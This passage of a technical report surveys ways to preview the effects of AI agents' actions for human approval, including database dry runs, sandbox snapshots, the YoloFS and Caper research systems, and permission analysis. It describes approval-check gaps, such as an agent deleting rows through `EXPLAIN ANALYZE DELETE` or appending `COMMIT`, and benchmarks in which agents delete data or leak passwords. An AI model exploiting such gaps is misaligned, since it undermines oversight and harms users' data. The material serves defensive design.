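| While Terraform waited for Azure to finish a slow resource | 7.79% |
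| After the deployment had apparently succeeded | 2.43% |

Even the errors in the first row appeared during deployment, after other resources may already have changed. The errors in the last row produced no error message. Typically, a later resource had overridden an earlier one, so the result did not match the files.

Zodiac generated the programs behind these figures to break rules, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary plans fail. The closest figure for ordinary use comes from a scan of the public projects, which found that 85 of them (2.0%) broke at least one of the rules. The rate in ordinary use could be higher, because the scan could miss violations of rules that Zodiac had not found and covered only 52 types of Azure resource. It could also be lower, because some of the public projects are probably abandoned or were never deployed.

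Simpler checks cannot replace a plan. The command `terraform validate` checks the files without consulting the cloud provider, and it flagged only 11.74% of about 500 rule-breaking programs, mostly for problems unrelated to the broken rules. *TerraProbe* (2026) tested 96 repairs that a small Gemini model made to insecure Terraform files. Of these, 87 passed `terraform validate`, but only 38 produced a plan. *TerraProbe* did not test whether those 38 would deploy.

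Terraform and similar tools can also have bugs. Spielmann and colleagues cite reports of Terraform losing track of a dependency, which left the order of operations undefined. They warn that such errors can omit a resource or remove an important one while the deployment appears to succeed. They do not estimate how often this happens.

When a deployment fails partway, only part of the plan takes effect, and repairing it can require changes that nobody approved. Qiu and colleagues describe a deployment meant to connect two private networks. Azure creates both networks and everything inside them, then rejects the connection because their address ranges overlap. Azure does not allow most direct changes to those ranges, so the fix is to destroy both networks and rebuild them with their contents.

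The order of operations matters most in a replacement. The shop's configuration specifies database version 5.7, which exists for MySQL but has never existed for MariaDB. The agent switched the engine to MariaDB without changing the version, so Terraform would destroy the old database, and AWS would then reject the request for the new one. The longer description given earlier, "then creates an empty database", would be wrong, because the shop would have no database. Terraform has a setting that creates the new resource before destroying the old one. With that setting on, the same mistake would produce an error message and leave the old database running.

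## Previewing database statements and file commands

An infrastructure plan can cover a database server, but it leaves out the rows inside. Agents change rows with statements in SQL, the language that most databases use. Suppose a bookshop keeps its customers in one PostgreSQL table and their orders in another, and someone asks an agent to clear out inactive customers. The agent proposes this:

```
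DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01' AND status = 'dormant';
```

The table has 50,000 customers, and 1,240 of them meet both conditions. The statement would also delete 8,600 orders, although it doesn't mention the orders table. Each order has a foreign key, a column that identifies the customer who placed it. This key has the option `ON DELETE CASCADE`, so when someone deletes a customer, the database deletes that customer's orders too.

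A shop owner who needs sales records for tax would care more about the second number than the first. The table below shows which previews include that second number.

| Preview | Customers | Orders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the matching rows | 1,240 | Not reported without a second query | One read of the table |
| Planner's estimate | About 60 | Not reported | Almost nothing |
| Run in a transaction and roll back | 1,240 | 8,600, if the program checks every table | The work of the real deletion, with locks on live data |
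| Run on a branch or copy | 1,240 | 8,600, if the program compares every table | Seconds to minutes of setup, and a second copy of personal data |

### Counting the matching rows

Replacing `DELETE` with `SELECT count(*)` produces a query that counts the 1,240 matching rows without changing anything. This takes milliseconds on a table of this size, but can take minutes on billions of rows. A similar query can fetch a few of the matching customers, which helps a person notice an error in the `WHERE` condition. If the sample includes the shop's largest wholesale buyer, the agent probably misunderstood what "dormant" means.

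The count omits the orders because the query reads only the customers table. The database keeps a list of its foreign keys, so a program can find the ones that refer to customers and count the matching orders with a second query. If other tables cascade from orders, the program needs further queries for those.

Triggers, which are code that the database runs automatically when rows in a table change, are harder to account for. A trigger might copy each deleted customer to an archive, or it might stop the deletion. According to PostgreSQL's documentation page *DELETE*, the number of rows deleted can be lower than the number that matched because a trigger can suppress some deletions, so a count of matching rows would overstate how many are deleted.

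### The query planner's estimate

Before PostgreSQL runs a statement, its query planner chooses the fastest way to find the rows. The `EXPLAIN` command shows this plan and an estimate of the number of rows, without running the statement. Planning took less than half a millisecond in the examples from PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*.

The estimates are based on statistics from a random sample of the table, and those statistics may be out of date. Exact estimates are "quite unusual in practice", according to the documentation. Errors can be much larger when a statement has several conditions. In one of the documentation's examples, the planner estimates that 100 of 10,000 rows meet one condition, 999 meet another, and 10 meet both. It calculates the last figure as 1% of 10% of the table, which is correct only if the two conditions are unrelated.

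In the bookshop, 2,000 customers (4%) haven't logged in since the start of 2024 and 1,500 (3%) have the status "dormant". The same calculation gives 50,000 × 0.04 × 0.03 = 60 customers. But the two conditions mostly describe the same people, so the true number is about 20 times higher. An administrator can reduce this error by having PostgreSQL collect statistics on combinations of columns, but a host application can't assume that one has.

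A program can also misread the output. In the documentation's `UPDATE` example, the top line gives `rows=0`, because the statement returns no rows to the user. The estimate of how many rows will change is on the line below.

Treating every `EXPLAIN` as harmless is a more dangerous mistake. With the `ANALYZE` option, PostgreSQL runs the statement and reports the real row counts. If a host application allowed any command that starts with `EXPLAIN` to run without approval, an agent could delete all 1,240 customers with `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE`.

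BigQuery, Google's service for analysing very large tables, has a dry run that checks whether a query is valid and estimates how many bytes it would scan, according to Google Cloud's *Dry run query*. Google bills many customers by the amount of data scanned, so the estimate is useful for describing a query's cost. It doesn't measure potential damage, because a statement that empties a small but important table would scan very little.

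### Running the statement and rolling it back

A transaction is a group of statements that the database applies together or not at all. A program can open one with `BEGIN`, run the real deletion, read the result, and then undo the deletion with `ROLLBACK`. Other users never see the rows disappear.

PostgreSQL responds to the deletion with `DELETE 1240`, which counts only the customers, although the transaction has already deleted their orders too. Adding `RETURNING *` lists the deleted customers but not their orders. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` shows how long the cascade took but not how many rows it removed. To get the number of deleted orders, 8,600, the program has to query `pg_stat_xact_all_tables` before it rolls back. This view counts the current transaction's actions on each table. Counting the orders before and after the deletion is less reliable while the shop is open, because new orders distort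 the result.

Cascades were even harder to see in MySQL until recently. According to Oracle, which develops MySQL, the storage engine carried them out internally, so the deletions were missing from the log that other systems use to follow changes. Version 9.6 logs these deletions and includes them in its row statistics (InfoQ, 2026).

In version 9.7, a cascade can also run the triggers on the tables it reaches. The setting that allows this is off by default, and Oracle recommends turning it on for single sessions first. If the setting is off in the session that runs the preview but on in the session that runs the real statement, the preview would miss whatever those triggers do.

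Rolling back restores the rows, but the preview can still have lasting effects:

- **Sequence numbers.** A sequence is a counter that supplies identifiers such as order numbers. PostgreSQL does not reclaim numbers after a rollback. If a trigger wrote a numbered archive entry for each deleted customer, the preview would use up 1,240 numbers and leave a gap. Gaps are usually harmless. Resetting a sequence with `setval` is worse, because the reset affects other users immediately and survives the rollback.
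- **Outside systems.** A trigger can call a function that contacts an email service. If it sends a farewell message to each deleted customer, the preview sends 1,240 emails to people who still have accounts.
- **Waiting.** The database locks the affected rows until the transaction ends. If one of the 1,240 customers tries to place an order, the order has to wait.

Because of the locks, the program should roll back as soon as it has the counts. If it kept the transaction open while a person read the approval request, it could block those customers all afternoon. Long transactions also force the database to keep old row versions it would normally remove, as Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) note in *BranchBench*.

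The preview can succeed even when the real deletion would fail, because databases can postpone some checks until a transaction commits and its changes become permanent. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* calls these checks "deferred". Rolling back the transaction skips them, but the program can force them to run by executing `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the rollback.

The program must also make sure that the agent's text contains only the statement being previewed. If the agent wrote `COMMIT;` after the deletion, the database would make the deletion permanent before the program's `ROLLBACK` arrived.

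### Running the statement on a branch

A branch is a separate, writable version of a database that shares all unchanged data with the original. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, markets branches as a way to test risky changes. According to Neon's *What Postgres platforms provide safe testing for risky migrations?*, a branch of a 100 GB database doesn't need another 100 GB of storage, and creating one puts no load on the original.

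A program can commit the deletion on a branch of the database, which runs the deferred checks too, without delaying anyone's order. It then compares every table with the original to find the 1,240 customers and 8,600 orders. Of the production systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt, which keeps a Git-like version history, fully supported both listing the differences between branches and merging them. With Neon, the program has to compare the tables itself.

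Branches can be slow to create and to read from. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many systems took seconds or minutes to create one. Ang and colleagues found that Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches, while Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Their tests imitate agents that try out many alternatives, in one case on 1,000 branches at once. An approval request needs only one branch, so the setup time matters more than the slower reads. A wait of a few seconds is reasonable before deleting customer records but tiresome before each of 200 small edits.

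Some databases can't create a branch quickly while in use. Amazon's standard PostgreSQL service, RDS, usually has to restore a full copy from a snapshot. PostgreSQL 18 can make a quick clone on some file systems, but only after everyone disconnects from the original, so a busy shop can't use it.

The preview also depends on the data in the branch. According to Neon's comparison, one kind of branch from Supabase, another hosting company, starts without production data. On such a branch, the agent's statement could delete 0 customers and 0 orders, and an approval request based on that result would make a dangerous statement look safe. The program should check that the branch has about 50,000 customers before it uses the preview.

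A branch that contains real data is a second copy of customers' personal details, which the company has to protect and then delete. Its triggers can also send real emails unless the host application blocks the branch's access to the network.

Neon can also return the live database to an earlier moment, but an approval request should not describe this only as "can be undone", because the restored database lacks every order placed after that moment. Those orders remain only in a backup branch, and someone has to copy them back. Paid plans keep one day of history by default, so a mistake the shop discovers after a long weekend may be too old to reverse this way.

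### Changes to the structure of a database

A schema migration changes a database's structure, for example by adding or removing a column. Row counts are a misleading measure of its effect, because a statement like `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone` removes no rows but erases every stored phone number. The query `SELECT count(phone) FROM customers` counts the values that would be lost, because it skips empty entries.

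A migration can also stop the shop from working while it runs. Many changes to a table's structure lock the whole table, so nobody can read it or write to it until the change finishes. Some changes take an instant and others rewrite every row, and the same change can be handled differently by different databases. When Ang and colleagues added a column with a default value, PostgreSQL only had to record the default once, while Dolt wrote the value into every existing row.

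Running a migration in a transaction and then rolling it back is a poor way to preview it on a live database, because the preview takes the same lock as the real migration and can cause the same outage. In MySQL, this method doesn't work for statements such as `ALTER TABLE`, which commit automatically and can't be rolled back.

A branch avoids both problems and shows how long the migration takes, but not how many people would have been waiting, since no customers use the branch. Some teams therefore add a rule based on size. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations*, suggests flagging every `ALTER TABLE` on a table with more than a million rows and using a tool that makes the change gradually. The rule will flag some changes that take an instant, but those false alarms do much less harm than an outage.

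Neon offers agents an MCP tool that runs a migration on a temporary branch first. In the tool's description, Neon instructs the agent to test the result and ask for confirmation before changing the main database. Like PocketOS's written rules, this is only an instruction to the model, so the host application should require the confirmation itself.

### Dry runs of file commands

Many command-line tools have a dry-run option. The `rsync` command copies one folder's contents to another, and with `--delete` it also removes files from the destination that aren't in the source. If an agent swaps the two folders, it can erase the newer files. With `--dry-run --verbose`, `rsync` lists the copies and deletions without making them.

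The `git clean` command deletes files that Git isn't tracking, so Git can't bring them back. With `-n`, it lists them instead. The preview needs the same options as the real command. `git clean -fdx` also deletes untracked folders and the files that a project has set Git to ignore, which often include local passwords. Its preview is `git clean -ndx`, because a plain `git clean -n` would leave those out. Even then, Git prints one line for a whole untracked folder, so a program has to count the files inside.

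A dry run would also have helped with the two Makefiles described earlier, one of which deleted the source code. `make -n clean` prints the commands in the "clean" step, so a reader would have seen `src/` and `.git/` in them. However, `make` still runs some lines during a dry run, including any that begin with `+`, so someone could write a Makefile that does its damage during the preview.

Each tool's author has to implement these dry runs because the operating system doesn't provide them. The code must skip every change when the option is on, and if the author overlooks one, the "preview" will make that change. A host application also can't preview every command by adding `-n`. In `sort`, for example, `-n` means "sort by number".

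PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administering computers, gives programmers a standard way to let users preview a command by adding `-WhatIf`. For example, `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` lists every file that the command would delete. Marquette explains in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* that the command's code calls a function named `ShouldProcess` before each change. With `-WhatIf` on, that function prints a message and returns "false", so the code skips the change but still runs everything outside those checks.

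Marquette also documents a case in which this fails. PowerShell users often share code as script modules. When a function in one module calls a function in another, the second function does not inherit the `-WhatIf` setting. Suppose a clean-up module calls an archive module to delete old files. Both modules can handle `-WhatIf` correctly when tested separately, but when a user previews the clean-up, the archive module deletes the files. Marquette calls this "very dangerous" and advises module authors to pass the setting explicitly in every call.

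Automated checks catch only the simplest mistakes. Microsoft's *ShouldProcess* describes a rule that flags any function that declares support for `-WhatIf` but never calls `ShouldProcess`. By that description, the rule would pass a function that calls `ShouldProcess` before only one of its three changes.

A complete dry run can still be hard to understand. In the forum thread *-WhatIf for function not working as expected for Invoke-CimMethod*, a user complained that the preview described the command's inner workings but left its effect unclear. An approval request that copied that output would be little better than one that showed the command itself.

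### Choosing a preview for a database change

A host application can choose a method in this order:

1. Look up the foreign keys and triggers on every table that the statement can reach. This changes nothing and takes little time.
2. If there are no cascades or triggers, count the matching rows. If the table is too large to count quickly, use the planner's estimate and label it as an estimate.
3. If there are cascades, and any triggers stay inside the database, run the statement in a transaction, read the counts for every table and roll back at once. Set a time limit of a second or two.
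4. If the statement exceeds that limit, changes the database's structure or sets off triggers that contact outside systems, use a branch with no network access.
5. If the data is too sensitive to copy to a branch, count the rows in the original database, follow the foreign keys with further queries and mark the triggers' effects as unknown.

The bookshop's database has one cascade, no triggers and a small table, so the third step is enough. The approval request can then read, "Deletes 1,240 customers and all 8,600 of their orders."

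## Running the action in a sandbox or snapshot first

A script that an agent has just written rarely has a dry-run option. The host application can instead run the real command, check which files changed, and then keep or undo the changes, much as a database commits or rolls back a transaction.

Suppose a photographer asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes `python3 tidy.py`, a script it has just written. The host application could then follow these steps:

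1. Save a snapshot of every file the command can reach.
2. Run the command in a sandbox without network access, and hold back its output.
3. Record which files the command creates, changes and deletes, which sensitive files it reads, and which addresses it tries to contact.
4. Turn the record into a short description, such as "Deletes 2,300 preview images and 14 original photos."
5. Show the description and ask for approval.
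6. Keep the result if the person approves. Otherwise, restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

The output has to wait because it may contain something the agent should not have, such as a password. Restoring the files would not remove the password from the agent's conversation.

### Copy-on-write storage and staging

If the photographer has 400 GB of pictures, copying them all before every command would take far too long. Copy-on-write storage avoids this because a new snapshot shares all its data with the live files, and the system stores a separate version only when something changes. If the script deletes 500 MB of pictures, the system keeps those 500 MB for the snapshot and never copies the rest.

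This makes it practical to take a snapshot after every tool call. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that does so. Compared with taking no snapshots, Planarian added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks, while full snapshots added 20%. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added under 3% and full snapshots added 59%. A quick snapshot can also finish while the model is still writing its next call, so the person may not notice it.

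Staging, a related method, leaves the real files unchanged. The system puts the agent's changes in a separate area and shows the agent a merged view, with its own versions where they exist and the originals everywhere else. The photographer's other programs still see the originals. If nobody reviews the changes, the real files stay as they were, whereas with a snapshot someone has to restore them.

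Git, which many programmers already use to keep old versions of their files, is only a partial substitute. Zhong and colleagues point out that it misses files outside the project and files it is set to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete.

### Earlier work on undoing what programs do

Operating-system researchers developed these ideas long before there were AI agents. *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) describes a system for programs that have to wait for an answer from a remote file server. The system guesses the answer, saves a checkpoint and lets the program carry on. If the guess is wrong, the system returns the program to the checkpoint. It holds back anything the program tries to send to the outside world until it has confirmed the guess, because it can't take back a message once it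 is sent.

*Operating System Transactions* (2009), by Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, described a way for a program to group several system calls so that either all of them took effect or none did, as in a database transaction. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file, delete one or contact another computer. A year earlier, Jain, Shafique and colleagues had built Solitude, which gave each untrusted program its own copy-on-write version of the file system.

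These systems group changes by program or by transaction. An approval request for an agent needs to group them by command, and a final review needs to group them by session.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that groups changes in both ways. It sits between the agent's commands and the real files, and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini's command-line tool. Every change goes into staging. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, and YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes so the user can still see what went wrong.

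At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the net changes and decides whether to commit them. The list omits any temporary file that the agent created and later deleted. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

Staging cannot undo a read, so YoloFS handles sensitive files differently. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, such as a private login key, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user to allow or deny access. The user can save the answer as a rule for that file, which then applies to every command. If the user does not answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

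Much of the engineering concerns speed. OverlayFS, the standard Linux tool for staging, copies a whole file when a program renames it, and it could not create more than about 50 snapshots in the researchers' tests. YoloFS stores a file's contents separately from its name, so it can rename a 4 GB video without copying it. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS took about as long as an ordinary file system, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

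To test whether agents could use this information, Zhong and colleagues set 11 tasks in which a routine command also damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in 10 of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8. In one task, a program that checks code for errors deleted two files. Claude considered this unusual for such a tool and went back to the previous snapshot. The researchers had not told it to look for destructive changes, but they had kept the projects small, at 10 to 41 lines of code, to make the damage easier to spot.

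In the other three tasks, the damage resembled part of the job. For instance, Claude saw that a deployment command had deleted the source code folder but treated this as normal. The deletion was still in staging, so a user could have rejected it. But no users took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would have caught the damage.

The researchers also tested 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of user interactions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Nearly all of the reduction came from files inside the project, where YoloFS never interrupted the agent. For files outside the project, the average fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Without YoloFS, Codex completed every task and also averaged 0.4 interactions.

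A program simulated the user and chose "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The count included an interaction only when the agent could not continue without an answer, so it left out the final review of the list of changes. A fair measure of the user's effort would include the time spent reading that list.

### Caper

Caper, Wu and colleagues' system, prompts for a decision after each command instead of at the end of the session. It runs the command in a container (a lightweight sandbox with its own files) with the network turned off. `strace`, a standard Linux tool, logs every system call the command makes.

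Most of that log is noise, such as the command loading its own software libraries. Caper measures what the container does at startup and subtracts this from the log. It then keeps four kinds of events: lasting changes to files, attempts to contact other computers, output, and reads of protected files. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. If a process read a file and then tried to send something, the report lists that file as a possible source of the data. When the output seems to contain a password or key, the report gives its type but not its value. The report also states whether the command finished and how many events the summary leaves out.

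In one case, an agent ran a script meant to check which software packages a project needed. Caper reduced the 165 KB log to a 3.4 KB report, which showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and then tried to contact outside addresses. The approver blocked the command.

The approver in these experiments was a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, not a person. A 3.4 KB report is about a page of dense technical text, so a host application would have to shorten it before showing it to a person.

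Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead an agent to cause a specific harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. The researchers built the other, YoloFS-Ext, from the tasks that Zhong and colleagues had used. It has 102 tasks in which the requested tool also damages an unrelated file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

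| | Harm in SABER | Harm in YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Six existing systems | 14.8% to 21.2% | 35.3% to 94.1% | 0% to 15.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers corrected what they considered mistakes in SABER's scoring, but Caper also did better under the original scoring, with harm in 9.0% of tasks compared with at least 16.0% for the existing systems. The fairest comparison may be within Claude Code, where they replaced the built-in automatic approver with Caper and kept the same models. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in SABER and from 62.7% to 6.9% in YoloFS-Ext.

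In SABER, Caper lowered the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 57.4% without an approver to 48.6%, and the agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask. In YoloFS-Ext, safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because Caper gave the agent the reason for blocking a command and the agent could find another way to do the task.

YoloFS was the best of the six existing systems in YoloFS-Ext, with harm in 35.3% of tasks. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that something other than the agent should judge the effects before the changes become final. But they scored the files as YoloFS would have handed them to the user, before any final review, so the 35.3% measures how often damage would have been left for the user to find, not how often it would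 have reached the real files.

### Comparing command text, predicted effects and observed effects

The earlier figures for predicted and observed effects come from a larger experiment, in which Wu and colleagues varied what the approver could see in YoloFS-Ext:

| What the approver saw | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The command and the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
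| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects instead of predicted ones | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and its observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

A report of observed effects lets the approver distinguish a dangerous tool from a harmless one that looks the same. Without the report, the approver could reduce harm only by being more suspicious of everything.

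Surprisingly, the approver did best without the conversation, possibly because the damage in this benchmark always affects a file not mentioned in the request, so the approver needs to know little about the request. But if the user had asked for a deletion, the approver would have to know which files the user meant.

Removing the changed lines from the report also raised harm, from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came from overwritten files, where the approver could see only that the size had changed. Deletions were clear with or without the changed lines. An approval request should therefore show what has changed inside an overwritten file, not just that it was modified.

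A report of observed effects does not make up for an approver's poor judgement. When a weaker model was the approver, the report cut the share of safe twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm did not fall (25.5% without the report and 33.3% with it).

Another experiment casts some doubt on how much the content of a description matters. Zhao and colleagues checked each action that an agent proposed and sent back feedback when they blocked one. Without checks, the agent scored 76.8 out of 100 for following safety rules. It scored 85.1 when the feedback came from a model's predictions of the effects, and 84.7 when it came from a sandbox. When the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, the score rose to 88.6, although the agent completed less of its work. So some of the benefit may come from making an agent stop and revise its plan, whatever the feedback contains. These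 results may differ from Caper's partly because Caper's reports go to a separate approver, whereas here the agent had to use the feedback.

Running commands in advance took little time. Caper's sandbox added about half a second to each approved command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, while the approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. The models cost $0.006 per SABER task with no approver, $0.017 with an approver that received no report, and $0.019 with an approver that received one. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the approver, not from observing the effects.

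### Predicting effects when nothing can run

Sometimes a trial run is impossible. If an agent wants to click "Place order" on a shop's website, the host application has no copy of the shop to test the click on. A language model can predict the result instead.

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early form of running actions in a sandbox. It uses a language model to write the result that a tool might return, so researchers can look for risky behaviour in agents without connecting them to real bank accounts or email. Invented results are good enough for that purpose if they are realistic. But an approval request needs to describe what will happen to a specific account or order, and as Wu and colleagues note, an emulated effect is only the model's prediction.

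Later researchers trained models, which they call world models, specifically to predict the state of an environment after an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other systems to train one. It suggests using the model to simulate settings where real actions would be irreversible, although mainly for training agents.

Training can make a model much better at predicting the next state. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 18.9% to 73.8% on a customer-service benchmark, and from 16.8% to 76.2% in a text-based simulation of household tasks. These figures use the same scoring rule as the training, so they may overstate the trained model's accuracy. Even by these figures, the trained model got about one prediction in four wrong.

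In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a basket is low-risk, for example, while posting a public review is high-risk. Leading models of early 2025 labelled fewer than 60% of the actions correctly and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training a small model on the data raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. Today's models may do better, but a risk level is also much easier to predict than a full description of the effects.

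*SeerGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to phones. It predicts the next screen and assesses the risk before the agent taps anything. Some models of this kind predict the next screen as text, and others as an image. *SafePred* (2026), a similar system for agents that operate computers, depends heavily on its underlying model. Open models without special training often raised false alarms by classifying reasonable exploration as dangerous.

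A correct prediction can also omit the fact that matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent installing a software update. The model correctly predicts that the update will install, but omits that it comes from an unverified source. Human judges found 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten models plausible. Yet in the unsafe cases, the models included only 23% to 38% of the evidence that should have settled the decision, even though it was on the page they had been given. In a smaller test, GPT-5.6 included 23% and Claude Opus 4.8 included 18%.

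This is a serious weakness in an approval request, because the reader may be able to check only whether it is plausible. Training fixed only part of the problem. After Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model to include the evidence, the model recovered 93% of that evidence. But it recognised only 26% of the cases where it should have asked the user, and usually blocked the action instead.

Prediction can also be expensive. When Zhao and colleagues had a model check every action before it ran, office-style tasks used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for).

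*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes Veer, a system that protects agents from manipulative websites and checks some of its predictions against the real page. For example, a shop might add a warranty to the basket without asking. Clicking "Checkout" is the right next step, but it would also buy the warranty. Veer predicts this from the contents of the page, plans how to remove the warranty, and compares the page with its prediction after each step. If the two differ, it makes a new plan. The agent continues only when the basket matches the user's request.

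Veer raised the share of tasks an agent completed without falling for a trick from 60.2% to 85.2% when each page had one trick, and from 38.2% to 67.6% when pages had several. On a separate shopping benchmark, the rate rose from 28.6% to 41.0%. Most of the benefit came from correcting the page. When Yang and colleagues had Veer block the action instead, the one-trick rate fell from 85.2% to 50.0% because the agent often could not finish the task.

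Veer makes these corrections on the live site, so it suits changes that are easy to reverse, such as removing an item from a basket. It can check its prediction about a step only after the step runs, which is too late for a payment.

### What a trial run cannot cover

A sandbox can restore files, but it can't recall an email, a payment or a change to someone else's database. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding such actions back while the agent works on local files, and releasing them only after approval. Once an email has gone out, the host application can only keep a record of it or compensate for it, for example by sending a correction.

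Holding an action back can interrupt the rest of the task. If the agent's next step needs the reference number of a payment, the agent can't continue until the payment is made, unless the host application supplies a made-up number. Everything after that point is then a simulation.

Turning off the network also changes what a command does. Suppose `tidy.py` uploads the photographer's original photos to online storage and then deletes them from the computer. In a sandbox with no network, the upload fails and the script stops, so the report lists no deletions, even though the script would delete every original with the network on. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder response. The script might then go on to delete the sandbox's copies, and the report would list those deletions, but only if the script accepts the placeholder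 as confirmation that the upload succeeded.

Another option is to let the sandbox contact approved addresses, such as a site that hosts software packages. The sandbox can discard a downloaded package afterwards, but it cannot take back information that the command sent in its request.

A copy of a system may also lack the real data, as an empty database branch does. If the host application tests `tidy.py` on a folder of 20 sample pictures, it might report 3 deletions when the real number is 2,314, so it should also report which data it used in the trial.

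Caper keeps the result of an approved trial instead of running the command again, because the command can behave differently the second time. Repeating commands can also cause problems when a person sends an agent back to an earlier point in its work. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the saved files and reuses the recorded results of earlier tool calls, so it would not send the same email twice. It restores only the files it has been tracking, so an approval request should not include a promise that the system can undo changes to other files.

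An honest description of the photographer's script would include the failed upload: "The script tried to upload 14 original photos to storage.example.com. The sandbox blocked the upload and the script stopped, so its later effects are unknown."

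## Working out who gains access from a permission change

A trial run reveals little when an agent proposes to change who has access to something. It would show one changed line in a list of permissions, but any harm would come later, when someone used the new access.

Suppose a charity asks an agent to let a contractor, Ida Berg, edit its website. The charity keeps its files on Google Cloud, and the agent proposes to add Ida to a group:

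```
group: web-editors
members:
    omar@charity.example
  + ida@agency.example
```

The edit looks like what the charity asked for. It would also let Ida read the charity's donor list, although the edit doesn't mention donors or files.

### Why the edit is a poor guide to its effect

An access policy is a set of rules. Each rule allows or denies a principal (a person, group or program) some action on a resource, such as reading the files in a storage bucket.

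Some systems let groups contain other groups, so a new member of one group can inherit the rights of several. On AWS, a user can also assume a role, which temporarily gives them that role's permissions, so a rule that lets someone assume a role lets them do everything the role can do. A "deny" rule on AWS overrides any "allow" rule, so adding an "allow" rule may have no effect, and deleting a "deny" rule can open a file to people whom an older rule allowed.

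Rules can also have conditions that depend on the details of each request. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes a message queue that accepts messages only if they come from a certain source. Adding the prefix `ForAllValues:` to that condition opens the queue to everyone, because AWS then checks the source only if the request includes one, and a request with no source passes.

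### Effective permissions

Effective permissions are what a person or program can actually do once the system has combined all the rules. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, define them as the decisions that the system returns for each possible request, where a request consists of a principal, a resource and an action. The effect of a policy change is then the difference between two sets of requests:

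```
gained = allowed after  - allowed before
lost   = allowed before - allowed after
```

For the charity, a program could work out the gains like this:

1. After the edit, Ida belongs to `web-editors`, which can edit the website.
2. `web-editors` is itself a member of the group `fundraising`, because a colleague once wanted the editors to have photos of events. Ida therefore belongs to `fundraising` too.
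3. `fundraising` can read four storage buckets: `event-photos`, `donor-list`, `bank-exports` and `grant-drafts`.
4. No denial or condition stops Ida from using these rights.
5. Ida could already read `event-photos`, which is public, so the program removes it from the list.

The approval request could then read, "This change lets Ida Berg, an outside contractor, edit the website. It also lets Ida read every file in three storage buckets (donor-list, bank-exports and grant-drafts), because all web editors belong to the fundraising group."

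The reason at the end suggests a fix. The approver can refuse and tell the agent to give Ida permission to edit the website without adding her to the group. However, the description is accurate only for the present. If someone gives `fundraising` access to a fifth bucket next month, Ida will be able to read that one too.

### Testing sample requests

A simple way to check a policy change is to test specific requests in a simulator, which evaluates them without carrying them out. Someone writes a list of questions, such as "Can Ida edit the home page?" and "Can Ida delete the donor list?" The simulator answers each question under the old and new policies, and a program lists the answers that changed.

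In this case, the new answers would be "yes" and "no", both reassuring. The test would miss the problem unless someone thought to ask whether Ida could read the donor list. AWS similarly argues, in a blog post about its policy language Cedar, that testing specific scenarios catches only obvious issues.

A program can test every combination of person, action and bucket if the lists are short. With 80 people, 3 actions and 40 buckets, there are 9,600 requests to test. This becomes impossible when rules have conditions, which may depend on the account or internet address a request comes from, because there are too many possible values. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues count 10<sup>12</sup> possible AWS account numbers and 2<sup>128</sup> possible addresses under IPv6, the newer internet standard, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*.

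### Replaying past requests

Google's Policy Simulator tests requests that people and programs have really made. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, it works in four steps:

1. It collects the access attempts that Google logged over the past 90 days.
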